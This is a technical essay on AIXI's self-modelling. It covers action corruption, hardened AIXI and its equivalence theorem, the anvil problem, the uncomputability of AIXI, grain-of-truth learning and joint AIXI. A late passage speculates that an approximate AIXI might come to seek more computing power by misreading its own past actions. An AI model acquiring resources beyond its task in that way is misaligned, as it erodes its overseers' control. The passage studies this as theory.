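None of the arguments for the thesis explains why AIXI does not predict its own actions, because the arguments from bets, vacuity and agency all concern whether an agent that could form a view about its own choice should do so. For the same reason, Hájek and Rabinowicz have not shown that anything is wrong with AIXI's formula. If they are right, though, an agent like AIXI could rationally hold the beliefs about its own choices that AIXI lacks, and some of those beliefs would be useful after the decision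 as well as before it. Unlike AIXI, Levi's diner can be astonished to find a glass of white in hand after settling on red, because by then the diner can be certain of drinking red.

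## What AIXI cannot learn about its own mistakes

Levi's diner, surprised by the glass of white, has evidence that something went wrong between the decision and the drink. AIXI could be in the same position if it ran on hardware that sometimes failed to carry out its choices. Whether it could learn from the failure depends on whether its history records the action as the choice it computed or the movement that followed. Wyeth approaches this problem through an example called the Heating Up game, although the game is about something slightly different.

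### The Heating Up game

The example comes from *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize (action P) or crack the box open and get all ten (action X). Working out how to do X requires reversing a hash, which takes far more computation than calculating one. A thermometer on the box measures the heat coming from the agent. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys its contents and the agent receives 0 whatever it does. Otherwise, it receives 1 for P or 10 for X.

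Soares argues that no environment in Hutter's framework can represent this game. If two agents both perform X, one that already knows the answer to the hash stays cool and gets ten prizes, while one that has to work it out gets nothing. Their actions are identical, and an environment's output depends only on actions and past percepts, so it cannot account for the difference. Scoring an agent at this game would also require saying what it could have done instead, for instance whether its particular hardware could have found X without overheating. Soares regards that as an open problem.

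Wyeth does not think the example is a good one. Suppose that a machine running an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its processor performs. Searching for X is then one of its actions, and it will learn from experience that the search heats the processor and empties the box. The search is worth 0 and P is worth 1, so it takes the single prize. If the approximation does not control its own calculations, it can still learn to predict that it will heat up but can do nothing about it, which Wyeth considers a somewhat unfair test. AIXI*tl* is in this second position. It performs an enormous search before every action, so it would find the box empty whether it chose P or X, even though it would correctly predict this.

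benjyhirsch suggested something similar in a comment on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), the post in which Soares announced the report. If the computer had sensors that detected its own heat, the agent would receive information about its hardware as ordinary observations. These sensors would improve the agent's predictions, but they would not let AIXI*tl* calculate less. The game exposes a gap in Hutter's framework, which doesn't account for the downsides of computing, but it isn't a case in which AIXI fails to learn something about itself.

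The example of the overheating machine, which prompted Wyeth's remark about planning, is an improved version of this game. The rise in temperature is still a percept, so AIXI can learn to expect it, but AIXI cannot learn to expect the unintended actions that follow.

### The radiation robot

Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler version to Wyeth. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where the radiation in some rooms is strong enough to flip bits in the robot's computer and make it misbehave. This is an example of *action corruption*, in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent computed.

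In an example with invented numbers, the robot can either work outside each day for a reward of 0.6 or enter a radioactive room with two buttons. The correct button gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, and the robot knows which is which. Half the time, though, radiation makes the robot press the button it didn't choose. If it enters and tries to press the correct button, it therefore gets 0.5 on average, which is less than it would get by working outside.

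Suppose first that the history records the button the robot actually pressed. Every entry in it then fits a simple pattern, in which the right button is followed by 1 and the wrong button by 0. AIXI learns this pattern perfectly. To value entering the room, it looks ahead to the buttons and takes the maximum:

$$\max(1,\,0)=1 .$$

Since 1 is more than 0.6, AIXI goes in. After 100 days it has collected a total reward of about 50 instead of the 60 it could have had outside, and on day 101 it goes in again. Its history contains about 50 presses of the wrong button, but none of them counts against any hypothesis AIXI takes seriously, because AIXI expected a wrong press to give a reward of 0, and it did. As Wyeth describes it, the robot would keep returning to the room with a plan to "just behave properly" this time.

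An agent that predicts its own presses can use the same records. It averages over what it expects to do in the room:

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5 ,$$

and stays out. It would need some experience to get there. Say that it starts out trusting itself about as much as if it had already seen nine right presses and one wrong one. After $n$ visits, half of which go wrong, its probability of pressing the right button is $(9+n/2)/(10+n)$. This falls to 0.6 at the thirtieth visit, and from then on one more wrong press is enough to keep the robot outside.

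Now suppose that the history records the press the robot intended. The records no longer fit the simple pattern, because "right" is sometimes followed by a reward of 0. AIXI has to explain these zeros as the room's behavior, and some of its hypotheses can do this. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.9 on a room where the right button always gives a reward and 0.1 on a room where either button gives a reward half the time.

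| Moment | Always pays | Pays half the time | Value of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first visit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| After "right" and a reward of 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| After "right" again and a reward of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

After a single failure, AIXI always stays out. It has learned the fault as a fact about the environment, which is enough to make the better choice, without learning that its own circuits are at fault.

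Defenders of AIXI sometimes say that tampering with its actions poses no special difficulty, and this is correct if the history records what AIXI chose. If choosing one action starts to have the effect of another after step 718, that is just a different computable environment, and AIXI already considers all of those. But the tampering leaves no trace that AIXI can use if the history instead records what the machine did.

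### The anvil problem

Action corruption also underlies the more famous anvil problem. Fox's encyclopedia entry, *Anvil Problem*, traces it to a 2008 comment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI and AIXI*tl* "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens, because they cannot conceive of an outside event changing how they compute. Fox attributes the problem to AIXI's definition, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action until the end of its lifetime. The planning formula therefore takes maxima even along branches of the tree in which something has crushed the hardware.

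This shows less than Yudkowsky claimed. AIXI cannot represent an anvil ending its ability to choose, but it can represent what it would receive afterwards. Its hypothesis class includes an environment that returns a black image and a reward of 0 forever after the anvil falls. It also includes environments that stop returning percepts, which AIXI's usual definition treats as no further reward. If AIXI gave these hypotheses enough weight, it would leave the anvil alone.

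AIXI would need evidence that an anvil can destroy it before one falls, and that evidence is hard to get. No anvil has hit it before, and its percepts have always continued. People are in the same position, but they can reason from smaller injuries. Drugs and blows to the head change how people behave, so a crushed brain presumably ends behavior. AIXI would have to reason the same way from minor damage to its own hardware, and the robot that records its actual presses cannot do so.

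Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil on its own head. He points out that people believed in an immaterial soul for much of history and mostly managed fine. Critics answer that pain kept those people safe, whatever they believed about the soul. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly.

A designer could give AIXI an equivalent of pain by adding sensors that reduce the reward when the robot's body is at risk. The designer would not need to explain to AIXI what its body is, since AIXI could learn to avoid the signals long before it learned what they meant. This is a sensible precaution, but it protects the robot only against damage the sensors detect, and a flipped bit may not trigger any of them. The argument from history is also weaker if believers in a soul needed pain to stay alive, because their survival then does not show that their beliefs were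 harmless.

When surgeons put electrodes into a patient's brain, the patient's behavior changes, and we conclude that thinking is a physical process. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could reach the same conclusion if engineers put electrodes into its computer. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about this for some time before they found that they were assuming different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

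### Two ways to continue after a mistake

AIXI's policy is the one with the highest expected value under its mixture $\xi$, starting from the first step. This determines what AIXI does after any history it could reach by following that policy. Other histories are *off-policy*, because they contain at least one action that AIXI would not have taken. AIXI's choices after such histories don't affect the value of its policy, since it would never reach them by following that policy. Wyeth and Hutter note in a footnote that an optimal policy need not follow the maximizing rule off-policy. A corrupted action puts AIXI into an off-policy history, and the original definition does not specify how it should continue.

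The natural way to fill the gap is to apply the planning formula to the history as it stands. AIXI then behaves as though it had watched a friend play the video game badly, seeing both the screen and the buttons, and had just been handed the controller. It can learn what the buttons do from the friend's mistakes, but however many the friend made, it has no reason to think it will make mistakes itself, as in the example of the robot that keeps going back into the room.

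Hutter and Wyeth's alternative replaces the actions in the record with the ones that AIXI would have chosen. Wyeth now calls it *hardened AIXI*, after the radiation hardening of electronics. At every step, the agent reconstructs its own past as follows:

1. It computes AIXI's first action, $a^*_1$, for which it needs no history.
2. It puts $a^*_1$ together with the first percept it remembers, $e_1$, and computes the action AIXI would take next, $a^*_2$.
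3. It continues in this way up to the present, at each step computing
$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}),$$
and then carries out the last action it has computed, or tries to.

This reconstructed history contains the real percepts but the intended actions, whatever the machine actually did. The method needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that the same calculation always gives the same action. At step $t$ it takes roughly $t$ times as long as planning once, which does not matter for an agent with unlimited computation.

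In the radioactive room, hardened AIXI reconstructs "right, then 0" where the log has "wrong, then 0", so it learns about the fault even though nobody recorded its intentions. The agents differ more if the radiation swaps every press. AIXI with the friend's definition tries to press the right button each day, presses the wrong one, and gets 0 for ever. Hardened AIXI learns that choosing "right" gives a reward of 0 and choosing "wrong" gives 1, so it chooses "wrong" and gets 1 each day. An agent that predicts its executed presses without reconstructing its intentions learns that it always ends up pressing the wrong button, so it stays outside for 0.6. Wyeth acknowledges that self-reflective AIXI has this limitation. This later agent predicts its own actions and copes with most other corruption without special hardening.

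Hardened AIXI ignores its actual actions except when they reach it as percepts, for example through a camera pointed at its own arm. It can then compare the movement it sees with the movement it computed, and learn that the two differ when engineers are working on its processor. People may be more like this than like the watcher in the armchair. We remember observations, such as hearing ourselves speak and seeing our hands take hold of things, but it is much less clear that we also keep a separate record of the decisions behind them. The comparison is loose, and Wyeth does not present it as a rigorous argument.

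### What the equivalence theorem proves

Hardened AIXI treats a fault in itself as a property of its environment, and a theorem makes this idea precise. Let $f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,e_{<t})$ be the probability that the machine carries out action $a'_t$ when the agent has computed $a_t$, given the earlier percepts and the actions already carried out. There are two ways to describe how $f$ interferes with an agent in an environment $\mu$.

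One is to count the interference as part of the agent. A policy $\pi$ then becomes the corrupted policy $f\circ\pi$, which computes an action as $\pi$ would and passes it through $f$ before it reaches the world. The other is to count the interference as part of the environment. This gives a new environment $\mu_f$, which receives the computed actions, corrupts them itself, and responds to the result:

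$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\parallel a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i}).$$

The sum covers every sequence of actions the machine might have carried out. To an agent in $\mu_f$, the interference is part of how the environment works.

Write $\mu^{\pi}(h)$ for the probability of the history $h$ when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$, and $\pi_{\text{hard}}$ for hardened AIXI's policy. The theorem is that for every sequence of percepts,

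$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{hard}}}(a'e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*(e)\,e_{1:t}),$$

where $a'e_{1:t}$ is the history with the executed actions and $a^*(e)\,e_{1:t}$ is the history with the reconstructed ones. Hardened AIXI with faulty hardware in $\mu$ is exactly as likely to receive any given percepts as ordinary AIXI with perfect hardware in $\mu_f$. Rewards are part of percepts, so the two agents also have the same expected reward.

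The proof starts from the probability of a history, which is the environment's probability for the percepts multiplied by the policy's probability for each action. For a corrupted policy, the probability of each executed action is a sum over all the actions that the agent might have computed. Hardened AIXI is deterministic, and its computed action depends only on the percepts, so every term in that sum is zero except the one for $a^*_i$. The history's probability is therefore the environment's probability multiplied by a product of $f$'s, each with $a^*_i$ as the computed action. Summing this over all sequences of executed actions gives the definition of $\mu_f$ with $a^*$ as its input. Ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$ takes the actions $a^*$ with probability 1 if it receives these percepts, so multiplying by that probability changes nothing and the two sides are equal.

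We can check this with the robot. Hardened AIXI enters the room and computes "right". The machine then presses right or wrong, each with probability 0.5, and gets 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so the probability of a reward of 1 is 0.5. In $\mu_f$, the button marked "right" gives a reward of 1 half the time, so the probability is the same.

The proof fails for the friend's definition at the step that reduces the sum to one term. Under that definition, the actions AIXI computes depend on which actions the machine executed earlier, so there is no single sequence $a^*$ to substitute into $\mu_f$.

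The theorem's argument works for any deterministic policy that reconstructs its past in this way, even a very bad one. Hardened AIXI therefore does as well with faulty hardware as AIXI would do in $\mu_f$, but the theorem does not establish how well AIXI would do there. Wyeth interprets the result as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable corruption. If $f$ and $\mu$ are computable, so is $\mu_f$, and AIXI's prior gives it positive weight. "Optimally" here means optimally according to that prior, and this does not guarantee that AIXI will explore enough to discover how $\mu_f$ works.

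The theorem also assumes that the function $f$ changes an action only on its way from the computation to the world, leaving the computation and the memory of past percepts intact. Real radiation could also flip a bit during the reconstruction. The agent would then compare its percepts with the wrong intentions, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### From small faults to anvils

The theorem suggests a way to keep hardened AIXI away from anvils, although the argument for it is informal. Before giving the agent powerful motors, engineers would let it observe the outside world and would also interfere with its processor in small, harmless ways. Because the interference would follow the laws of physics, an agent with a good model of physics could describe the faults with little extra code, so hypotheses of the form $\mu_f$ with a realistic $f$ would gain weight. These hypotheses would predict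 that a crushed processor corrupts every later action, perhaps with a reward of 0 from then on. The agent would then have a reason to avoid the anvil, because it would believe that damage to the processor stops its choices from taking effect, even though it could not believe that the processor produces those choices.

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that learning physics might do AIXI more harm than good. If physics determines what the computer sends to the motors, a hypothesis could predict everything AIXI sees without reading its actions. Under such a hypothesis, AIXI's choices make no difference.

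Even if AIXI gives a high weight to the hypothesis that its choices don't matter, it chooses using the hypotheses in which they do. Suppose the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.9 and predicts a reward of 0.5 whatever AIXI does. It adds 0.45 to the value of every action, so the other hypotheses, with a total weight of 0.1, decide the choice. *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that AIXI still has no reason to protect its physical machine, because in the worlds where its outputs matter, they matter regardless of what happens to the machine.

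The reply is that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as inputs. A hypothesis that uses those inputs to predict how the robot's arm will move can be short and exactly right. A hypothesis that ignores them must derive AIXI's choices from the physics of its processor, which takes more code, and no hypothesis in AIXI's class can do this perfectly. So while the hardware works properly, hypotheses in which AIXI's choices matter should get more weight. This alone would not answer Christiano, but hardened AIXI can also learn when its choices stop mattering. The remaining hypotheses then include ones in which damage to the machine reduces reward. Wyeth expects hardened AIXI to end up believing that it has free will exactly when it does.

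One critic accepted that an approximation of AIXI might reason well about damage but doubted that it could reason as well about improvements. A machine can estimate what it would do with half its memory by running a smaller version of itself, but it has no comparable way to find out what a version ten times as capable would choose, let alone what would follow if that version upgraded itself in turn. It might infer from rough trends that more computing power generally helps, but not which decisions would change. Wyeth agreed that improvements may be harder to understand than damage, and left open whether hardened AIXI could pursue more computing power for good reasons.

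It might also pursue more computing power. A real machine can only approximate AIXI's choices, and more computing power improves the approximation. If the machine reconstructs its past after an upgrade, it may find that it would now choose differently at many earlier steps. Those old actions would look corrupted, even though the hardware had carried them out faithfully. Since such discrepancies would become rarer with each upgrade, the machine might conclude that computing power prevents corruption and try to get more. Wyeth could not prove that this would happen, because an approximation's choices may change back and forth before they settle.

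Hardened AIXI can learn about its hardware only from how interference with that hardware affects its observations and rewards. A person who had never been ill or injured could still infer that they have a brain from seeing other people's. Wyeth suspects, but is not certain, that hardened AIXI could not make the corresponding inference from seeing other computers, and could not think of a practical task on which this would make it perform worse.

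## Why AIXI is not among the hypotheses it considers

Hardened AIXI works out which actions it intended in the past, but it does not predict its future actions. To predict them, an agent needs hypotheses that generate its actions as well as its percepts, and at least one of those hypotheses has to be right about the actions. AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses, but none of them could fit AIXI itself. The explanation starts from an argument about prediction that was not originally about agents.

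### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Hilary Putnam used the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal method of learning from experience. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version. Imagine a predictor that sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and assigns a probability to the next bit. It should meet two conditions:

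1. On every sequence that a program can print, its probability for the correct next bit approaches 1.
2. A program can compute its probabilities.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. If one could, we could write a program that runs the predictor at every step and prints whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable, so the predictor would have to learn it. But the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it doesn't learn the sequence.

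Laplace's rule of succession is a simple computable predictor. After $k$ ones in $n$ bits, it gives another one a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If we print a 1 whenever the two bits are equally likely, the rule's own bad sequence begins like this:

| Ones so far | Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit we print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/5 | 0 |
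| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence alternates, a pattern that is easy to notice. We could improve the rule to detect alternation, but the improved rule would fail on another sequence.

Solomonoff's mixture $M$ meets the first condition, so it must fail the second. It learns computable sequences with few mistakes, and Leike explains why. Suppose the program that prints the sequence has a weight of $2^{-100}$ in the mixture. Whenever $M$ assigns the wrong bit a higher probability, it assigns the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability can never fall below $2^{-100}$, so $M$ can make at most 100 wrong predictions, however long the sequence is.

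Putnam's argument does not refute $M$, because $M$ is only lower semicomputable and no program can compute which bit is less likely under $M$. $M$ even belongs to the class of lower semicomputable mixtures, although it dominates everything in that class. This might suggest that Solomonoff's prediction method belongs to the class of methods it learns from.

Sterkenburg shows that $M$'s predictions cannot be approximated from below, even though $M$ itself can. A prediction is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and a ratio of two rising bounds can fall as well as rise. Suppose a program could approximate these predictions from below. We could then print ones until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, print a 0, and repeat. Each wait would end, because a sequence that continued with ones forever would be computable, so $M$'s probability for the next 1 would converge to 1. The resulting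 sequence would be computable and contain infinitely many inserted 0s, each of which $M$ would give a probability below 1/2. This is impossible, because $M$'s predictions converge to the truth on every computable sequence. The predictions are therefore only limit-computable.

Stopping the approximation early does not help either, because any computable rule for when to stop and use the current estimate produces a computable predictor, which has its own bad sequence. Enlarging the class to include all limit-computable predictors does not help because Putnam's argument then works again for machines that have a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program will ever stop. According to Sterkenburg, the same thing happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks uncomputable problems by how many such devices, each more powerful than the last, are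 needed to solve them.

### From predictors to agents

One could try to repeat the argument with AIXI in place of the predictor. If AIXI's policy were computable, an environment could run it and reward the agent only for choosing a different action. By this argument, AIXI would have to learn to act differently from itself.

But AIXI is not guaranteed to learn this. A predictor sees the correct bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the action it took. AIXI might take the same unrewarded action forever, correctly predict zero reward each time, and never discover that the other action would be rewarded. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that this can happen even to an agent whose prior includes the true environment. If one wrong action could do permanent harm, such an agent avoids the actions it considers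 dangerous and may never explore enough to correct its prior.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found a proof that does not rely on exploration. Their environment $\mu$ gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy. Once the agent deviates, it receives 1 at every step from then on. If AIXI's policy is computable, so is $\mu$, and AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight $w_\mu$. The proof then runs as follows:

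1. AIXI follows its policy in $\mu$ and always receives 0. It learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the value it expects from continuing approaches 0.
2. The hypothesis $\mu$ predicted every one of those zeros with certainty, so its weight never falls below $w_\mu$.
3. Under $\mu$, deviating is worth 1. Averaged over all the hypotheses, it is therefore worth at least $w_\mu$.
4. At some point, continuing is worth less than $w_\mu$. Deviating is then better, so the policy that continues was not optimal after all.

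For example, if $w_\mu$ is 0.001, AIXI's policy stops being optimal once AIXI expects less than 0.001 from it. This holds even if AIXI has never tried the other action, because the small weight on $\mu$ is enough to make that action attractive. The proof works for any universal machine, so no prior of this kind makes AIXI computable.

It follows that no lower semicomputable hypothesis can describe AIXI's policy either. Once we fix a rule for breaking ties, AIXI takes one action after each history. If a lower semicomputable hypothesis always gave that action probability 1, we could keep improving its lower bounds on the actions' probabilities until one passed 1/2. That action would be AIXI's, so the policy would be computable.

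No hypothesis in the class matches AIXI in all circumstances, but some can match particular histories that AIXI might produce. For example, if AIXI finds that the left button always gives a reward of 1 and presses it forever, a very short program can print "left, 1, left, 1" and so on.

### How far out of reach

Leike and Hutter also worked out what computing AIXI's actions would require beyond an ordinary computer. In their notation, $\Delta^0_1$ means computable and $\Delta^0_2$ means limit-computable, or equivalently, computable with a halting oracle. $\Delta^0_3$ requires a stronger oracle that answers halting questions about machines with a halting oracle, and $\Delta^0_4$ requires one stronger still. The table gives the levels they proved sufficient.

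| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| Endless lifetime, counting rewards only in futures that never end | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |
| Endless lifetime, counting every reward | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |

The environments AIXI considers are lower semicomputable, which is below $\Delta^0_2$, and those that are certain to keep returning percepts are fully computable.

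Allowing a small error lowers the problem by one level of the arithmetical hierarchy because of ties. If two actions have different values, better and better approximations eventually show which is higher. If the values are equal, the approximations never establish that they are, and an exactly optimal agent needs to know this to apply a fixed tie-breaking rule. An agent that only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value can take either action.

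The two versions with endless lifetimes differ because some of AIXI's hypotheses may stop returning percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further rewards. Hutter's original formula for endless lifetimes leaves out the reward of 1 because the environment ends, so the agent chooses the action that gives 0.01. Leike and Hutter's alternative counts every reward, so the agent chooses the action that gives 1. The alternative is also a level easier to compute.

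AIXI is hard to compute mostly because it does not know its environment. If an agent knew that it was in a particular computable environment that never ends, and its discounts were computable, a program could find a policy within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best one. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter proved that even approximation is uncomputable, but only for certain universal machines. One of these machines gives half its weight to an environment with two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if a certain program halts and 0 if it does not. Any agent within 1/9 of the optimum takes the second action exactly when the program halts, so computing its choice would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do in general. The proof that exact AIXI is uncomputable does not cover every approximation, because an agent allowed an error larger than $w_\mu$ can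 forgo the gain from deviating.

### Why learning needs a grain of truth

A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the process that generates the data. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993 to study players who learn to predict one another. The condition matters because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero.

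Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 3/4 or that it is 1/4. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, each head triples the odds in favor of the first and each tail divides them by three. When heads are four ahead, the odds are 81 to 1 and the agent gives the next head a probability of 0.74, which falls to 0.26 when tails are four ahead. In a series of fair tosses, the lead never stops switching between heads and tails, so the agent's prediction never settles on 0.5.

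A small initial weight delays learning but does not prevent it. If the fair coin starts with a weight of 0.001 and the two biased coins split the rest equally, the fair coin has about half the weight after 48 tosses with 24 heads, and more than 0.999 after 100 tosses with 50 heads.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this, known as *merging of opinions*. Let $P$ be the true process and $Q$ the agent's prior. If $Q$ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $P$, then

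$$\sup_A\,\big|\,Q(A\mid x_{<t})-P(A\mid x_{<t})\,\big|\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

with $P$-probability 1. Here $x_{<t}$ is the data so far, and the supremum is the largest disagreement about any event $A$, including events in the infinite future such as "this button will always pay". A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the condition, because $Q$ then dominates $P$.

The condition is also close to necessary. Leike cites a converse by Kalai and Lehrer, which assumes that $Q$ gives positive probability to every finite sequence that $P$ could produce. Under that assumption, if $Q$'s probabilities merge with $P$'s in this strong sense, then $Q$ gave positive probability to every event that $P$ did.

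Without a grain of truth, an agent loses the general guarantee of learning, but it can still sometimes predict well. Leike's example is a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number $r$. Solomonoff's mixture gives zero probability to the event that the frequency of heads converges to exactly $r$, so its probabilities never merge with the true ones. But some computable biases are arbitrarily close to $r$, so the average error of the mixture's short-range predictions shrinks to zero.

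For agents that reason about other agents, the difficulty is to find a class of policies that contains the best response to any belief about that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small class from Kalai and Lehrer that works. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain round or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes a policy that defects only after the other player has. A player who is sure that the other is using one of these policies should cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is itself a policy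 in the class.

Leike and colleagues note that this no longer holds if a single familiar policy, tit-for-tat, is added to the class. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against someone who might be playing tit-for-tat, cooperating again after a defection can be worthwhile, so the best response may fall outside the class. They call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Including every possible policy doesn't solve the problem, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each one a positive weight.

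AIXI's prior contains a grain of truth about its percepts whenever the environment is lower semicomputable. This holds even though AIXI's policy is harder to compute than its hypotheses, because AIXI takes its actions as given. The difficulty of computing the policy becomes a problem if the environment contains a second AIXI, whose actions reach the first one as percepts, or if the agent's hypotheses have to predict its own actions.

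### Joint AIXI

The obvious fix is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, which gives an agent that Wyeth and Hutter call *joint AIXI*. Researchers had generally assumed that this agent would fail, and that assumption motivated the work on reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter investigated the agent because Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof that it fails.

Let $\xi_U$ be Solomonoff's mixture over sequences in which actions and percepts alternate. Each hypothesis $\nu$ in the mixture now gives a probability to the next action as well as to the next percept. Joint AIXI uses AIXI's planning formula but takes its percept probabilities from $\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. An action now changes the weights before any percept arrives, by the same rule that percepts follow:

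$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\nu(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\xi_U(a_t\mid h_{<t})}.$$

In the earlier example with two noisy buttons, the agent starts with a weight of 0.75 on $L$, the hypothesis that left is the better button. Suppose that $L$ also assigns probability 0.9 to the agent pressing left, while $R$ assigns it probability 0.3.

| Moment | Weight of $L$ for AIXI | Weight of $L$ for joint AIXI |
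|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After pressing left | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| After left and a reward of 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| After left and a reward of 0 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

After a reward of 0, AIXI favors $R$, but joint AIXI still favors $L$ because it also treats its own left press as evidence for $L$. Pressing right instead would have cut the weight of $L$ to 0.30 before any reward arrived. Joint AIXI uses these altered weights to compare the buttons, so its reasoning is evidential, meaning that it judges an action partly by what taking it would indicate about the world.

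Predicting actions in this way does not by itself keep the robot out of the radioactive room. If the robot enters every day and radiation randomizes its presses, its history comes from a computable process, so joint AIXI would learn that half its presses go wrong. But its planning formula would still take the maximum over the two buttons, so joint AIXI would value the room at 1, as AIXI does, and go in again. To benefit from its predictions, an agent must also use them in place of the maxima over later actions.

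### What joint AIXI fails to learn

Joint AIXI's actions need not come from any process in its hypothesis class, so Wyeth and Hutter ask whether the mixture can still learn how the environment responds in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the actions. In their simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward.

For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the reward matching the action does not converge to 1. This follows from a theorem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. It happens because some programs stop producing output, so Solomonoff's mixture always assigns some probability to the sequence ending.

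The proof first constructs a finite string $z$ after which the mixture $M$ gives a high probability that no more bits follow. We choose a number $n$ and compute increasing lower bounds on $M$. Whenever the bound for the current string followed by some bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, we add the opposite bit to the string. Each added bit excludes a continuation with probability above $2^{-n}$, so the string must eventually stop growing. Its two one-bit continuations then have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$.

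The string $z$ itself is much more probable, because a program can print it from this recipe and the number $n$. Specifying $n=1000$ takes about 20 bits, so $z$ has a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, up to a constant factor, while its continuations together have a probability of at most $2^{-999}$.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings, for larger and larger $n$, into one infinite sequence. We can use it as the sequence of actions and let the environment copy each one as the reward. We can easily turn a program that stops after printing the actions so far into a slightly longer one that also prints the copies and stops just before the last copy. The mixture therefore keeps assigning probability to the history ending between an action and its reward, and at infinitely many steps its probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount.

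If the shortfall is 0.1, then after 100 such steps joint AIXI's mixture gives the whole reward sequence a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and this probability approaches zero as the steps continue. AIXI's mixture contains the copying environment with a fixed weight, so it never gives these rewards a probability below that weight. The ratio of joint AIXI's probability to AIXI's therefore has no positive lower bound, which means that joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's either.

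$\xi_U$ dominates the distribution over whole histories that any lower semicomputable policy and environment produce together, but this doesn't guarantee that it predicts the percepts well given the actions. Suppose a fair coin chooses the actions and the environment copies each one as the reward. Each possible history of $n$ steps then has probability $2^{-n}$, so $\xi_U$ must give it at least a fixed multiple of $2^{-n}$. If $\xi_U$ predicts some of the actions better than a coin would, it can predict the rewards badly and still meet this requirement.

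The failure is also fairly mild. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit stays above some positive constant, and that one can still use $M$ to identify the correct bit in the long run. Joint AIXI would not come to expect the wrong reward. However, it multiplies rewards by their probabilities, so an unjustified expectation that the history is about to end could still distort its choices.

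### Two ways to restore learning

The first remedy, proposed by Solomonoff, removes the possibility of an ending by dividing the probability of each next symbol by the total for all of them. If the mixture assigns probability 0.30 to the correct reward, 0.01 to the wrong reward and 0.69 to an ending, the normalized probability of the correct reward is $0.30/0.31$, or about 0.97. Predictions from $M$ are already only limit-computable, so normalizing does not make them harder to compute.

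Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized mixture learns any computable pattern in selected bits, even if the remaining bits have no pattern. Suppose some computable rule correctly predicts every second bit. We can use the rule to detect a program's first wrong bit and halt the program there, so that it prints only a finite string. The paper credits Steffen Lempp and colleagues with the result that programs that print one finite string and halt account for a vanishing share of the mixture's probability along any infinite sequence. The probability of a wrong bit therefore goes to zero.

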